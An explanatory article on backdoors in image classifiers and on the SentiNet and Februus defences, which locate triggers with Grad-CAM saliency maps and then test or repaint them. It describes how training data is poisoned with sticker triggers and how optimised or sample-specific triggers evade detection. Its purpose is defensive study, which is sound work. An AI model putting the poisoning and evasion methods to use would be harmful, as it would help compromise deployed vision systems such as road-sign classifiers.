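# Locating and removing image backdoor triggers with saliency maps at inference time

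## What is an image backdoor, and why might a saliency map reveal its trigger?

An image backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in an image classifier, a neural network that sorts images into a fixed set of classes. The classifier works normally on ordinary images. When an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the classifier assigns it to a target class that the attacker chose beforehand. The trigger can be as simple as a sticky note on a road sign or a pair of glasses on a face. Some papers call a backdoor a Trojan.

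One group of defences leaves the suspect model unchanged and inspects each image as it arrives. These defences compute a saliency map, a heatmap that scores how much each part of the image contributed to the prediction, and treat the highest-scoring region as a possible trigger. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, paste that region onto other images and count how many of their predictions it changes. Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019), in *Februus*, cut the region out and use a second network to fill the hole. Both methods assume that a pattern strong enough to override the rest of an image will also score highest on the map.

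### Planting a backdoor

Backdoors are a practical worry because many users send training to a cloud provider, or download a finished model and adapt it, instead of training their own from scratch. In the threat model of *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), a user sends a trainer a network design and training images, and the trainer sends back the weights. The user does not fully trust the trainer, so she measures accuracy on images she kept back and accepts the model only if the accuracy is above some threshold. A malicious trainer has to pass that test and still control what the model does when the trigger appears. The test cannot detect the backdoor because those images contain no triggers.

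If the attacker could redesign the system, he could add a second network that looks for the trigger and overrides the first. The user has fixed the design, though, so the trigger detector has to fit inside the weights of the ordinary network. Gu and colleagues achieved this by poisoning the training set. They picked a random fraction of the training images, stamped the trigger on copies of them, gave the copies the label the attacker wanted, added them to the training set and trained as usual. Training lowers the error on clean and stamped images together, so the network learns the real task and the attacker's rule at once. (Poisoning is the commonest route but there are others: an attacker can also edit the weights of a finished model.)

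Their first test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as one of the triggers. For each of the 90 possible ordered pairs of digits, they trained a network to label the first digit as the second whenever the trigger was present. Error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network without a backdoor, and at most 0.09% of the digits with the trigger did not get the attacker's label. The attack is easy on MNIST because that corner is always dark in the original images, so nothing else there interferes with the trigger.

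The second test is closer to real use. Gu and colleagues took a detector that finds American road signs and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs, and poisoned its training images with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. They tried a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, and relabelled stop signs bearing the sticker as speed-limit signs. The accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

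| Network | Average accuracy, clean signs | Accuracy, clean speed-limit signs | Stamped stop signs labelled "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

All three backdoored networks look acceptable judged by their averages, but the middle column shows that the bomb network lost 12 points on clean speed-limit signs. A user who checked each class might have questioned that drop. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that a physical trigger can work, but not how often.

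An attacker needs to poison only a small fraction of the training images. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) stamped a trigger on 600 of 50,000 MNIST training digits. The resulting network assigned 99.86% of stamped digits to the target class and classified 98.86% of clean ones correctly. Doan and colleagues found that poisoning 1% of the training images could give complete control, although they used 10% in their main experiments to match earlier work.

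Gu and colleagues then found three groups of neurons in the road-sign network that were active only when the sticker was present. The neurons were in the last convolutional layer, which is the last layer that retains the positions of things in the image. They survived when a simulated user retrained the network's final layers to classify Swedish signs. The adapted network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on stamped ones, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network adapted from a model without the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues multiplied the input weights of those neurons by 20, accuracy on stamped signs fell to 45.1%, while accuracy on clean signs fell only to 68.3%. So the backdoor was concentrated in a small part of the network, in the layer from which the saliency method below takes its data.

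### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two numbers describe a backdoored model f. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test images that the model classifies correctly, or the probability that f(x) = y for a test image x with true label y. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images that it assigns to the target class t, or the probability that f(T(x)) = t, where T is the operation that adds the trigger.

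Papers calculate attack success rate in different ways. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) excludes images that already belong to the target class, while *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that uses the whole test set. The difference is small when an attack succeeds but matters when it is defeated. With ten equally common classes, a perfect classifier that ignores the trigger scores 0% if target-class images are excluded, but 10% on the whole test set, because a tenth of the images belong to the target class anyway.

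A defence should lower the attack success rate without reducing clean accuracy. A defence that does both can still give wrong answers on triggered inputs. If the repaired system labels a stop sign "warning", the attack has failed, but the car still does not stop. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, therefore count a repair as a success only when the model returns to the true class. For systems that detect triggers but don't repair the output, Gao and colleagues use the false rejection rate, the share of clean inputs the system rejects, and the false acceptance rate, the share of triggered inputs it accepts. Because it is easy to improve either rate by worsening the other, both are needed to judge a system.

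### What the defender has to work with

At inference time, the defender has a model already in use that may contain a backdoor, and receives one image at a time. He does not know the trigger. Gao and colleagues point out that it can have any shape, colour, size and position, and that an attacker is very unlikely to hand over samples of it. If someone else trained the model, the defender cannot screen the training data either. According to *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), defences at this stage are most useful when retraining or inspecting the model is impractical.

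The defender usually has some clean images. SentiNet needs a small set to test suspect regions on, and Februus needs a larger set, which can be unlabelled, to train the network that repaints the removed region. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy classify defenders by their access to the model. A white-box defender can read the model's weights, a black-box defender can only submit images and see predictions, and a grey-box defender has something in between, such as part of the weights or a validation set. SentiNet and Februus both need white-box access because their saliency maps depend on the model's internal values.

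### Computing the heatmap

Both systems use Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed to explain the decisions of convolutional networks. These networks process an image through layers of small filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are large where the image contains whatever that filter responds to. Grad-CAM combines the feature maps of the last convolutional layer into one heatmap for one class.

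1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Call them A₁, A₂ and so on, with Aₖ(i, j) for the value of map k in row i and column j.
2. Take the score y of the class in question, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. For the defences this is the class the model has just predicted.
3. Compute the gradient of y with respect to every cell of every map, that is, how much y would change if that cell's value rose slightly.
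4. Average the gradients over the Z cells of each map, which gives the map a single weight:

   αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

5. Multiply each map by its weight, add the results cell by cell, and replace negative sums with zero (the ReLU function):

   L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ)

The last step, a ReLU, keeps only the evidence in favour of the class. Selvaraju and colleagues reason that cells with negative sums probably belong to other classes in the image, and they found that without the ReLU the map sometimes highlights more than the desired class. The whole computation takes one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, and the network doesn't need to be retrained or redesigned.

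For example, suppose the last layer has two feature maps, each two by two cells. The first has a 4 in the bottom right cell, zeros elsewhere, and a weight of 0.5. The second has a 2 in the top left cell, zeros elsewhere, and a weight of −0.2.

| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 | −0.2 × map 2 | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 2 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
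| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The heatmap's high values are all in the bottom right. To turn them into a region of the image, the defender enlarges the heatmap to the size of the image and applies a threshold. Chou and colleagues keep everything above 15% of the maximum. The result is a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the suspect region.

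On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell of this toy heatmap covers 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the image. A sticker 20 pixels across would fill about 3% of a cell, and the heatmap wouldn't show where in the cell it was. Real networks have finer grids, but their maps are still coarse. VGG and AlexNet, the two examples Selvaraju and colleagues give, end in 14 by 14 grids, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-pixel image. Coarse maps may make triggers harder to detect in practice. When Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on the backdoored road-sign detector from *BadNets*, it caught 85% of the attacks, compared with 99% on a tampered face-recognition model. They suspected that the detector's coarser grid was the reason, since it was 12 by 12 and the face model's was 16 by 16. That is a reasonable guess, but the two models also differed in task and type of attack.

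Step 4 also loses information, because averaging discards which cell each gradient came from. The weight of 0.5 in the example could come from a gradient of 2 in the bottom right cell and zero in the other three, in which case the heatmap is correct. It could equally come from a gradient of 2 in the top left cell and zero in the other three. Grad-CAM would then still highlight the bottom right cell, even though a small change there would not affect the score. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks (2020)* criticizes the averaging because it limits how well the map shows the places that the prediction depends on.

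### Why the trigger should be the hottest region

A backdoored network might classify a stop sign with a yellow note on it as "speed limit". The octagon, the red paint and the word STOP should still raise the score for "stop", as they do in a clean network. But Grad-CAM is computed from the score for "speed limit", and hardly anything in the image except the note can raise that score. The cells over the note should therefore carry most of the positive weight. Doan and colleagues describe the effect as a bias that the trigger introduces into the network's decision and that leaks information about the trigger's location.

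The argument depends on the trigger being universal, meaning that it works on almost any image. Attackers want this because they can then use the same trigger on different images. But a universal trigger has to override whatever else the image contains, and Gao and colleagues showed how strong this effect is. They blended a handwritten 8 with other randomly chosen digits and found that the predicted class varied with the blend. After they stamped the trigger on the same 8, the network predicted 7, the target class, every time. They saw the same contrast with a thousand blends for each of several digits.

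The heatmap may still highlight more than the trigger. The target class only needs the highest score, and ordinary image content can contribute to that score too. In one face-recognition example, the heatmap covered both the trigger and the face, presumably because facial features count towards any identity. Chou and colleagues had to subtract the heatmaps of other likely classes to isolate the trigger.

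A bigger difficulty is that every heatmap has a hottest region, even when the image contains no trigger. The heatmap for a clean stop sign probably peaks on the sign. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy note that cutting out the hottest region and checking whether the prediction changes does not show whether that region is a trigger, because removing the main object can also change the prediction.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions, nothing separates a trigger from an ordinary feature of the data. They pasted hats onto cat images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and kept the correct label "cat". The trained model then leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared. A similar effect can occur without tampering, since adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make a model that nobody attacked predict "tennis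 ball". They therefore assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, where strength is the change in the model's output when one more training example contains the feature. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor, and a defence would have no reason to prefer the weaker one. Their defence screens training data, so it doesn't help someone who has only a finished model, but that person also has to assume something about the trigger.

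### Four assumptions

Defences that locate and then test or remove a trigger assume four things about it.

- The trigger is localized: it occupies a small connected part of the image. Chou and colleagues defend this by pointing to physical attacks, where the attacker has to place an object or sticker in front of a camera. A faint pattern blended over the whole image leaves no region to find.
- The trigger is salient, so that the heatmap for the target class peaks on it. An attacker who controls the training has an obvious motive to weaken this link.
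- The trigger is universal. SentiNet needs this directly, because pasting a region onto other images reveals nothing if the trigger works on only one of them.
- The trigger is removable without destroying the object. A note below the word STOP leaves most of the sign visible, whereas one that covers the whole sign leaves nothing to classify.

SentiNet and Februus depend on these assumptions to different degrees. SentiNet doesn't need to recover the true class, so it doesn't need the last assumption. Februus doesn't test the region on other images, so it should depend less on the trigger being universal, although Doan and colleagues designed it with universal triggers in mind.

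### Rejecting or repairing the input

A defender who suspects that an image contains a trigger can reject the image or repair it. Rejection suits a door with face recognition. Gao and colleagues describe a backdoor triggered by black-rimmed glasses, which let anyone wearing them pass for a person with higher privileges. If the system rejects a visitor's face, the visitor can take the glasses off and try again, or a guard can check. A false alarm delays the visitor by a minute, while a correct one also warns the owner that the model itself probably contains a backdoor.

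A self-driving car that discards an image of a stop sign still has to decide whether to brake, so it needs the sign's true class quickly. Doan and colleagues, whose main example is a stamped stop sign, cite about 100 milliseconds as an acceptable delay for a self-driving system. Repairing the image gives the car a class to act on. According to *ODPure* (2026), a paper on protecting object detectors, the early approach to this kind of purification was to find the trigger with Grad-CAM and repaint the spot.

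Repair can damage clean images, which rejection leaves unaltered. Februus cuts a region out of every image and repaints it without first checking for a trigger, and nearly all of those images are clean. Doan and colleagues report that cutting without repainting lowered performance by as much as 10%.

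## How does SentiNet tell a trigger from an ordinary salient object?

The heatmap peaks somewhere in every image, with or without a sticker, so SentiNet needs another test to decide which images to reject. Chou and colleagues cut out the marked region, paste it onto clean images and see what the model predicts. A sticker that works as a universal trigger should make the model classify most of those images as "speed limit". An ordinary piece of a photograph shouldn't have that effect unless it is large enough to hide what was there before, and a second trial with noise checks for this.

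SentiNet needs a few hundred clean images but no examples of the attack and no retraining. Chou and colleagues wanted one method for every attack that uses a small, reusable pattern, so they also tested it on adversarial patches, which fool models that nobody has tampered with. The short version for a 2020 security workshop covers only those patches, so readers need the longer paper for the backdoor experiments.

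### Proposing other classes

SentiNet first classifies the whole image and treats the result as the suspect class. For the stop sign with a sticker, this is "speed limit". SentiNet then looks for other classes that the image might contain. It uses selective search, an algorithm that divides a picture into many candidate segments based on its patterns and edges, and the model classifies each segment separately. SentiNet discards the segments classified as the suspect class and keeps the k most confident of the remaining predictions.

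The trigger is small, so some segments should contain none of it. The model should classify those segments as it would a clean image, so a segment showing the octagon without the sticker should be classified as "stop". Chou and colleagues recommend setting k slightly above the number of classes that an image in the dataset usually contains. ImageNet images contain about 1.5 classes on average, so they use k = 2.

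The true class will often be among these proposals, but SentiNet uses them only to narrow down the suspect region.

### Cutting out the region

Next, SentiNet computes a Grad-CAM heatmap for the suspect class and one for each proposed class, and applies the 15% cut-off to each. With k = 2, this gives three masks. The mask for "speed limit" should cover the sticker, but it may also cover some of the sign, since speed-limit signs and stop signs share features.

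SentiNet removes the extra area by subtracting the mask of each proposed class from the mask of the suspect class. Suppose the "speed limit" mask covers two cells over the sticker and three over the octagon, and the "stop" mask covers the same three octagon cells and four others. Subtracting the "stop" mask leaves only the two sticker cells.

Subtraction can also damage the trigger. If the sticker slightly raises the score for "stop", the "stop" mask will include part of the sticker, and subtracting the mask will remove that part. SentiNet therefore tests the original mask as well as one reduced mask for each proposed class, which gives three candidate regions per image when k = 2.

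### The transplant test

SentiNet copies the pixels under a mask and pastes them onto each of 100 clean test images. It then counts how many of the resulting images the model assigns to the suspect class. The higher the count, the more likely the masked region is a trigger.

Chou and colleagues describe counting misclassifications, but their pseudocode adds one to the count only if the new prediction equals the suspect class. If the suspect class is "speed limit" and a pasted region makes the model call a warning sign a stop sign, the count doesn't change. This already removes some of the errors that any obstruction would cause.

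Large ordinary objects can still resemble triggers in this test, because the model recognizes them after they are pasted onto other images. Suppose a clean photograph shows a dog that fills most of the frame. The model predicts "dog", Grad-CAM marks the dog, and SentiNet pastes it onto a picture of a bus. The dog now hides most of the bus, so the model reasonably predicts "dog" again. If this happens on most of the test images, the dog gets nearly as high a count as a trigger.

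### Why the test needs an inert pattern

SentiNet uses a control to test whether a salient region changes predictions merely by covering parts of the image. It fills the region's shape with an inert pattern, such as random noise, pastes it onto the same test images and records the model's average confidence in its predictions. Noise doesn't look like any class, so it can only affect the model by covering things up. If confidence stays high, the shape leaves enough of each image visible, so covering cannot explain why the original region changed so many predictions. If confidence collapses, covering is enough to explain those changes.

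Here is how three regions might score. The numbers are invented to show the pattern.

| Region | Share of the image | Test images given the suspect class (of 100) | Average confidence with noise instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker trigger | 4% | 94 | 0.88 |
| Dog filling most of its photograph | 60% | 71 | 0.22 |
| Bird in the distance | 3% | 3 | 0.90 |

SentiNet pastes each salient region onto other images, then repeats the test with noise of the same shape. A trigger sticker changes almost every prediction while the noise barely matters, so the sticker's content must be responsible, not the area it covers. A dog also changes most predictions, but noise in its shape makes the model unsure. A bird is too small to change much in either test.

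Without the control, the defender would have to choose a cut-off for the count alone. A cut-off of 50 would reject the dog and every other close-up, while raising it to 80 would accept the dog but also a sticker that works on 75 images out of 100.

The noise control also limits SentiNet to small triggers, because noise in the shape of a very large trigger would disrupt the model just as noise in the shape of the dog does. According to Guo and colleagues, SentiNet assumes a small trigger with recognisable edges. The size assumption matters more, since Grad-CAM locates the trigger and the edge-based segmentation only supplies the other classes.

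### The curve around clean images

Each region now has two numbers, the share F of test images that it converts to the suspect class and the average confidence C when noise replaces it. Chou and colleagues considered a fixed threshold for each number but found it hard to choose the thresholds and to decide which number should count for more. They used clean images to set the boundary instead. Clean images can have a high F only when C is low, so on a plot with C on the horizontal axis and F on the vertical axis, they leave the top right corner almost empty, and triggers should fall there.

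According to *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (2023), which independently tests SentiNet, the defender computes F and C for 400 clean images and fits a curve along the boundary of the points. A few clean points fall outside the curve, and the defender uses their distances from it to set a threshold. At inference time, SentiNet rejects an image if its point lies farther outside the curve than the threshold.

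To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the boundary is the straight line F = 1 − C. A point lies outside it if F + C is more than 1, and its distance from the line is (F + C − 1)/√2. If the clean points outside the line are about 0.05 away from it, the defender sets the threshold at that distance. The results for the three regions in the table are then as follows.

- The sticker has F + C = 0.94 + 0.88 = 1.82. Its distance is 0.82/√2, or about 0.58, so SentiNet rejects the image.
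- The dog has F + C = 0.71 + 0.22 = 0.93, which is inside the line. SentiNet accepts it.
- The bird has F + C = 0.03 + 0.90 = 0.93, also inside the line.

By the same calculation, a small trigger with C at 0.88 keeps the distance under 0.05 and escapes detection only if F is below about 0.19. Such a trigger would fail on roughly four images in five, so it would be of little use to an attacker. This assumes that the mask has captured the trigger. If Grad-CAM marks the wrong place, SentiNet pastes a harmless piece of background and F is close to zero, however strong the trigger is.

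Because the curve comes from clean images alone, the defender doesn't have to guess the trigger's shape, colour or position. However, SentiNet treats anything unusual as an attack. Some clean images contain small objects that strongly suggest a class, such as the tennis ball that Khaddaj and colleagues found could change an ImageNet prediction, and these could also land outside the curve.

### The two backdoor experiments

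Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on two backdoored models. One was a VGG-16 face-recognition network that an attacker had trojaned by altering the finished model rather than poisoning its original training. SentiNet detected 365 of the 368 attacks that fooled this network (99.2%).

The other was the road-sign detector from *BadNets*, which uses the Faster R-CNN design. SentiNet detected 114 of the 134 successful attacks (85.1%) and wrongly flagged 19 of 145 benign images (13.1%). The paper's text is inconsistent about which figure is the missed-attack rate and which is the false-alarm rate, so the counts are a better guide. Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 78% to 90% for the detection rate and about 9% to 20% for the false-alarm rate.

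The suspicion that coarse heatmaps caused the weaker result is plausible. When a heatmap cell is much larger than the sticker, the cut-out region includes much of the sign around it. Noise in that larger shape hides more of each test image, so C falls and the point moves towards the area where clean images lie. A coarse grid could also explain the false alarms if it made clean regions more erratic and pushed some of them outside the curve, but Chou and colleagues didn't test either effect separately.

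A false-alarm rate of 13% would be a serious problem on the road, where nearly all signs are clean. Suppose a car passes 100,000 signs, of which 100 carry a trigger. SentiNet would catch about 85 of them and reject about 13,000 clean signs, so about one alarm in 155 would be correct.

The detection rates here cover only attacks that fooled the model, which is reasonable because a sticker that changes nothing does no immediate harm. The share of stamped images that still mislead the protected system also depends on the attack success rate. If an attack works on 90% of stamped signs and SentiNet misses 15% of those, about 13 or 14 of every hundred stamped signs are still misread.

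### The 96% and 95% averages

Chou and colleagues report that SentiNet on average caught 96.22% of attacks (the true-positive rate) and accepted 95.36% of benign images (the true-negative rate). The short workshop version gives both averages but none of the backdoor experiments behind them.

The averages match those of the five digital-attack rows in the longer paper's results table. Two of those rows are for the attack on the face model, so the averages count it twice. Counting it once would lower the true-positive average by less than one percentage point. The averages also leave out the test with a physical, printed patch.

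The bigger issue is that averaging the rows hides the spread between them. The road-sign model is one row of five, and the other four average about 99% true positives, so the overall 96% describes neither group well. Anyone deciding whether to use SentiNet on a new model would want to know which group it is likely to resemble. SentiNet also rejected fewer than 5% of benign images on average, but 13% on road signs.

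### Tests by other researchers

*Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) rebuilt SentiNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, mainly to attack it. Its comparison case, an ordinary backdoor not designed to evade detection, shows how much the 15% cut-off matters.

| Mask cut-off (share of the heatmap's maximum) | Overlap between mask and trigger | Accuracy in separating triggered from clean images |
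|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.653 | 99.3% |
| 25% | 0.656 | 97.1% |
| 35% | 0.659 | 99.3% |
| 45% | 0.553 | 99.3% |
| 55% | 0.370 | 99.3% |

The mask never matched the trigger closely, and at the highest cut-off the overlap was little more than a third, yet triggered and clean images were just as easy to separate. Apparently the cut-out region doesn't need to contain the whole trigger, so the exact cut-off isn't critical. However, the accuracy figures overstate SentiNet's performance because they come from a classifier trained on both triggered and clean images, whereas a real defender has only clean ones. They show that F and C carry enough information to detect the attack, but not that a curve fitted to clean images would detect as much.

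*Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* is closer to real use because it fits the curve to clean images, as Chou and colleagues intended. Its setting is unusual because the attacker puts the backdoor in a visual prompt and leaves the model unchanged. A visual prompt is a border of learned pixels that a user adds around an image so that a ready-made model can perform a new task. The test used 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images for each of four models: a ResNet-50, a Big Transfer model, a network trained on Instagram photographs, and CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and text.

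The attacker used two kinds of trigger. The fixed trigger was a small patch in the bottom right corner of the image. The optimised trigger was a patch in the centre, whose pixels the attacker tuned together with the prompt.

| Model | Fixed trigger: attacks missed | Fixed trigger: clean images rejected | Optimised trigger: attack success rate | Optimised trigger: attacks missed | Optimised trigger: clean images rejected |
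|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0 | 9.2 | 61.6 | 37.1 | 12.2 |
| Big Transfer | 8.3 | 8.5 | 96.4 | 63.8 | 8.1 |
| Instagram | 1.0 | 11.3 | 93.0 | 74.4 | 8.7 |
| CLIP | 35.2 | 9.1 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 6.5 |

SentiNet did well against the fixed trigger on three of the models and badly on CLIP. Whenever it missed a fixed trigger, Grad-CAM had failed to locate the trigger accurately. SentiNet missed most attacks that used the optimised trigger on three models, for the same reason.

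The ResNet-50 result for the optimised trigger may look worse than it is. The trigger fooled that model only 61.6% of the time, so about 38% of the triggered images did no harm, and SentiNet missed 37.1%. If the test counted the harmless images, as its definition of a miss suggests, they could make up most of the misses. Chou and colleagues would have excluded them. This explanation doesn't apply to the other three models, because the attack worked on more than nine images in ten.

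A comparison with STRIP suggests that SentiNet's weakness is in locating the trigger. STRIP, a detector based on the blending experiment of Gao and colleagues, flags an image if its prediction stays unusually stable when other images are blended over it. Like SentiNet, it needs a trigger that works on many images, but it doesn't need to find the trigger first. Against the fixed trigger, STRIP missed at most 1.35% of attacks on any model and rejected at most 3.65% of clean images. Against the optimised trigger, it missed 87.2% of attacks on ResNet-50, where the attack was weak, but between 3.3% and 7.75% on the other three models. The triggers on those three models therefore still dominated the prediction under blending, and SentiNet missed them because its heatmap pointed elsewhere.

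The ResNet-50 result for the fixed trigger also complicates Chou and colleagues' explanation for the missed road signs, which was that the detector's 12 by 12 grid was too coarse. On images 224 pixels wide, the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet-50 has a 7 by 7 grid. If the testers took their heatmaps from that layer, as is usual, SentiNet caught all 1,000 triggered images with an even coarser grid. Grid size alone then can't explain the misses, although the trigger's size relative to a cell also matters.

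In this test, SentiNet rejected between 6.5% and 12.2% of clean images, which is closer to the road-sign model's 13.1% than to the average of under 5%. Anyone deploying SentiNet should probably expect it to reject about one clean image in ten.

Some papers that claim to defeat SentiNet never run the transplant test. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020), which gives each image its own faint pattern, describes SentiNet as comparing the heatmaps of different images. It shows that Grad-CAM misses the pattern and concludes that the attack bypasses SentiNet. This is probably right, since a pattern made for one image shouldn't work when pasted onto another, but the heatmaps alone don't give a detection rate.

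The same shortcut is less convincing in *MakeupAttack* (2024), where the trigger is a style of make-up on a face. The heatmaps highlight the face, which the paper counts as a failure to find the trigger, but the cut-out region may well include the make-up. Pasting that region onto other photographs would show whether it triggers the attack. Any face also carries its owner's identity, so the noise control would matter a great deal, and a region that large might pass as benign anyway.

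### How long it takes

Chou and colleagues report a delay of about 2.5 seconds per image. This includes only 0.1 seconds for the forward pass, in which the model classifies its inputs, so the class proposals are the main cause. Selective search has to divide the image into segments and the model has to classify them before SentiNet can subtract any masks.

The allowance of 0.1 seconds is optimistic. Chou and colleagues measured 2.5 seconds for the forward pass, which would bring the total to nearly 5 seconds. Classifying the pasted images is a large part of the work. Three masks, each tested on 100 images with the suspect region and on the same 100 with noise, need 600 classifications. A defender with enough hardware can run them in parallel, which is presumably how the time could be reduced. Guo and colleagues give the total as three times that of ordinary inference, which is hard to reconcile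 with either total because ordinary inference would then have to take more than 0.8 seconds.

Chou and colleagues mention other ways to propose segments, including sliding windows and networks trained to suggest regions. Detectors such as Faster R-CNN already contain such a network, which could supply the segments with little extra computation. A delay of a few seconds is tolerable for face recognition at a door, but it is at least 25 times the 100 milliseconds that Doan and colleagues cite as acceptable for a self-driving car.

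## How does Februus remove a trigger and repair the image?

Februus cuts the hottest region of the saliency map out of every image, clean or not, and repaints the hole. This should remove the trigger if there is one, but on a clean image it removes part of the sign or face, so the repair has to be good enough for the model to recognize what is left. Februus adds at most about 30 milliseconds, partly because Doan and colleagues left out SentiNet's test of whether the region is a trigger. It also returns a class for every image, while SentiNet gives a self-driving car only an alarm.

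### The steps for one image

1. The model classifies the image. A stop sign with a flower sticker comes out as "speed limit".
2. Februus computes the Grad-CAM heatmap for that class and scales it so that the highest value is 1.
3. It cuts out every part of the image where the heatmap exceeds a threshold and fills the hole with a box of neutral grey.
4. A second network, trained to complete damaged pictures, repaints the box.
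5. The original model classifies the repaired image, and Februus returns that class.

Februus doesn't change the model's weights, so the backdoor remains, and the defence works only if every image goes through these steps first.

Februus adopts SentiNet's use of Grad-CAM, but it does not propose other classes or subtract their heatmaps, so any heat on the sign itself stays in the mask. Its thresholds are much higher than SentiNet's 15%, probably because a mask that is too wide erases part of the picture in Februus, whereas in SentiNet it distorts a score.

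Februus never decides whether an image contained a trigger, so the owner doesn't learn that the model has a backdoor. Comparing the predictions from steps 1 and 5 would be a way to find out that takes little compute. *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (Do, Harikumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a defence that includes this check, but filters the whole image instead of cutting out a region. The defence discards the image if the two predictions differ and otherwise keeps the prediction. Adding the check to Februus would produce an alarm, but the car would again have no class for the signs that carry a trigger.

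### How much to cut

Doan and colleagues call the threshold the sensitivity parameter. Suppose the scaled heatmap of the stop sign is 1.0 over the middle of the sticker, 0.75 over its edge, 0.55 over part of the octagon and below 0.3 elsewhere. Februus removes only the middle of the sticker at a threshold of 0.8, the whole sticker at 0.7, and the sticker plus part of the octagon at 0.5.

The defender has clean images but no triggered ones, so he can see what a threshold costs but not whether it is low enough to remove a trigger he has never seen. The rule that Doan and colleagues use is to cut as much as clean images can bear. The defender tries different settings once, before deployment, and picks the one that removes the largest region while accuracy on a held-out test set falls by less than 2%. They applied the rule to four datasets:

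- CIFAR-10, the small photographs in ten classes, where the threshold came out at 0.7.
- GTSRB, German road signs in 43 classes, at 0.8.
- BTSR, Belgian road signs in 62 classes, at 0.5.
- VGGFace2, from which they took photographs of 170 people, at 0.7.

The German traffic signs tolerated the least cutting. One plausible reason is that the images are only 32 pixels wide and several classes are speed limits that differ in a single digit. If the saliency map is hottest over that digit on a clean sign, the digit is cut out, and no repair network can recover whether it was a 3 or an 8.

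Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Mask and Restore*, tried thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and found that a lower threshold removed more triggers but reduced clean accuracy more. They work on a stricter problem, in which the defender has only the stream of incoming images and so can't tune the threshold.

Tuning also needs labels, because accuracy can't be measured without them. Doan and colleagues assume that the defender has a correctly labelled test set, which is reasonable, since the defender needs one to check the model's accuracy before accepting it. But their comparison with other defences lists Februus as needing no costly labelled data, which is strictly true only of the repair network. A defender without labels could perhaps measure how often repair changes the prediction for a clean image. A backdoored model is accurate on clean images, so this rate should be close to the accuracy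 lost.

### Training the repair network

Without repainting, accuracy drops by up to 10%, probably because the grey box hides part of the object and the model was not trained on faces or road signs with a grey rectangle in the middle.

Februus repaints the box with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained together. A generator produces images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Doan and colleagues trained their GAN by covering parts of clean images with grey masks and having the generator fill in the missing parts. The original picture is the correct answer, so nobody has to label anything. The masks had random sizes, shapes and positions because the trigger could be anywhere. Once the system is in use, it places the mask using the heatmap.

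The generator G receives an image x and a mask M, which is 1 inside the hole and 0 outside it, and returns a repaired image x̃ = G(x, M). The first part of its loss is the reconstruction loss:

L_rec = E ‖M ⊙ (G(x, M) − x)‖₂

Here E is the average over the training images and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so only differences inside the hole count. On its own, this loss tends to produce blurred repairs, because when a missing pixel could have been either red or white, the prediction with the lowest expected error is something like pink.

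Doan and colleagues use two discriminators, which penalize blur because it makes a repair look unlike a real photograph. The global discriminator evaluates the whole image, and the local one evaluates only the region under the mask. A repair with realistic red paint that doesn't continue the letters in STOP might pass the local discriminator but fail the global one. A smudge that fits the overall layout might pass the global discriminator but fail the local one.

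Each discriminator D gives an image a score, with higher scores for images that look real. Its loss is that of a Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty, a variant that Doan and colleagues chose because it trains stably and keeps supplying the generator with useful gradients:

L_D = E[D(x̃)] − E[D(x)] + λ · E[(‖∇D(x̂)‖₂ − 1)²]

The first two terms are smallest when repaired images score low and real images score high. The last term, the gradient penalty, increases the loss when the slope of the score differs from 1 at images x̂, which are mixtures of a real and a repaired image.

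The penalty stops the discriminator from lowering its loss by inflating its scores. Suppose real images score 3 on average, repaired ones score 1, and the slope is 1. The loss is 1 − 3 = −2. If the discriminator doubles all its scores, the first two terms fall to −4, but the slope rises to 2. With λ set to 10, the penalty adds 10 · (2 − 1)² = 10 and the loss rises to 6. The discriminator therefore has to lower its loss by getting better at telling real images from repaired ones.

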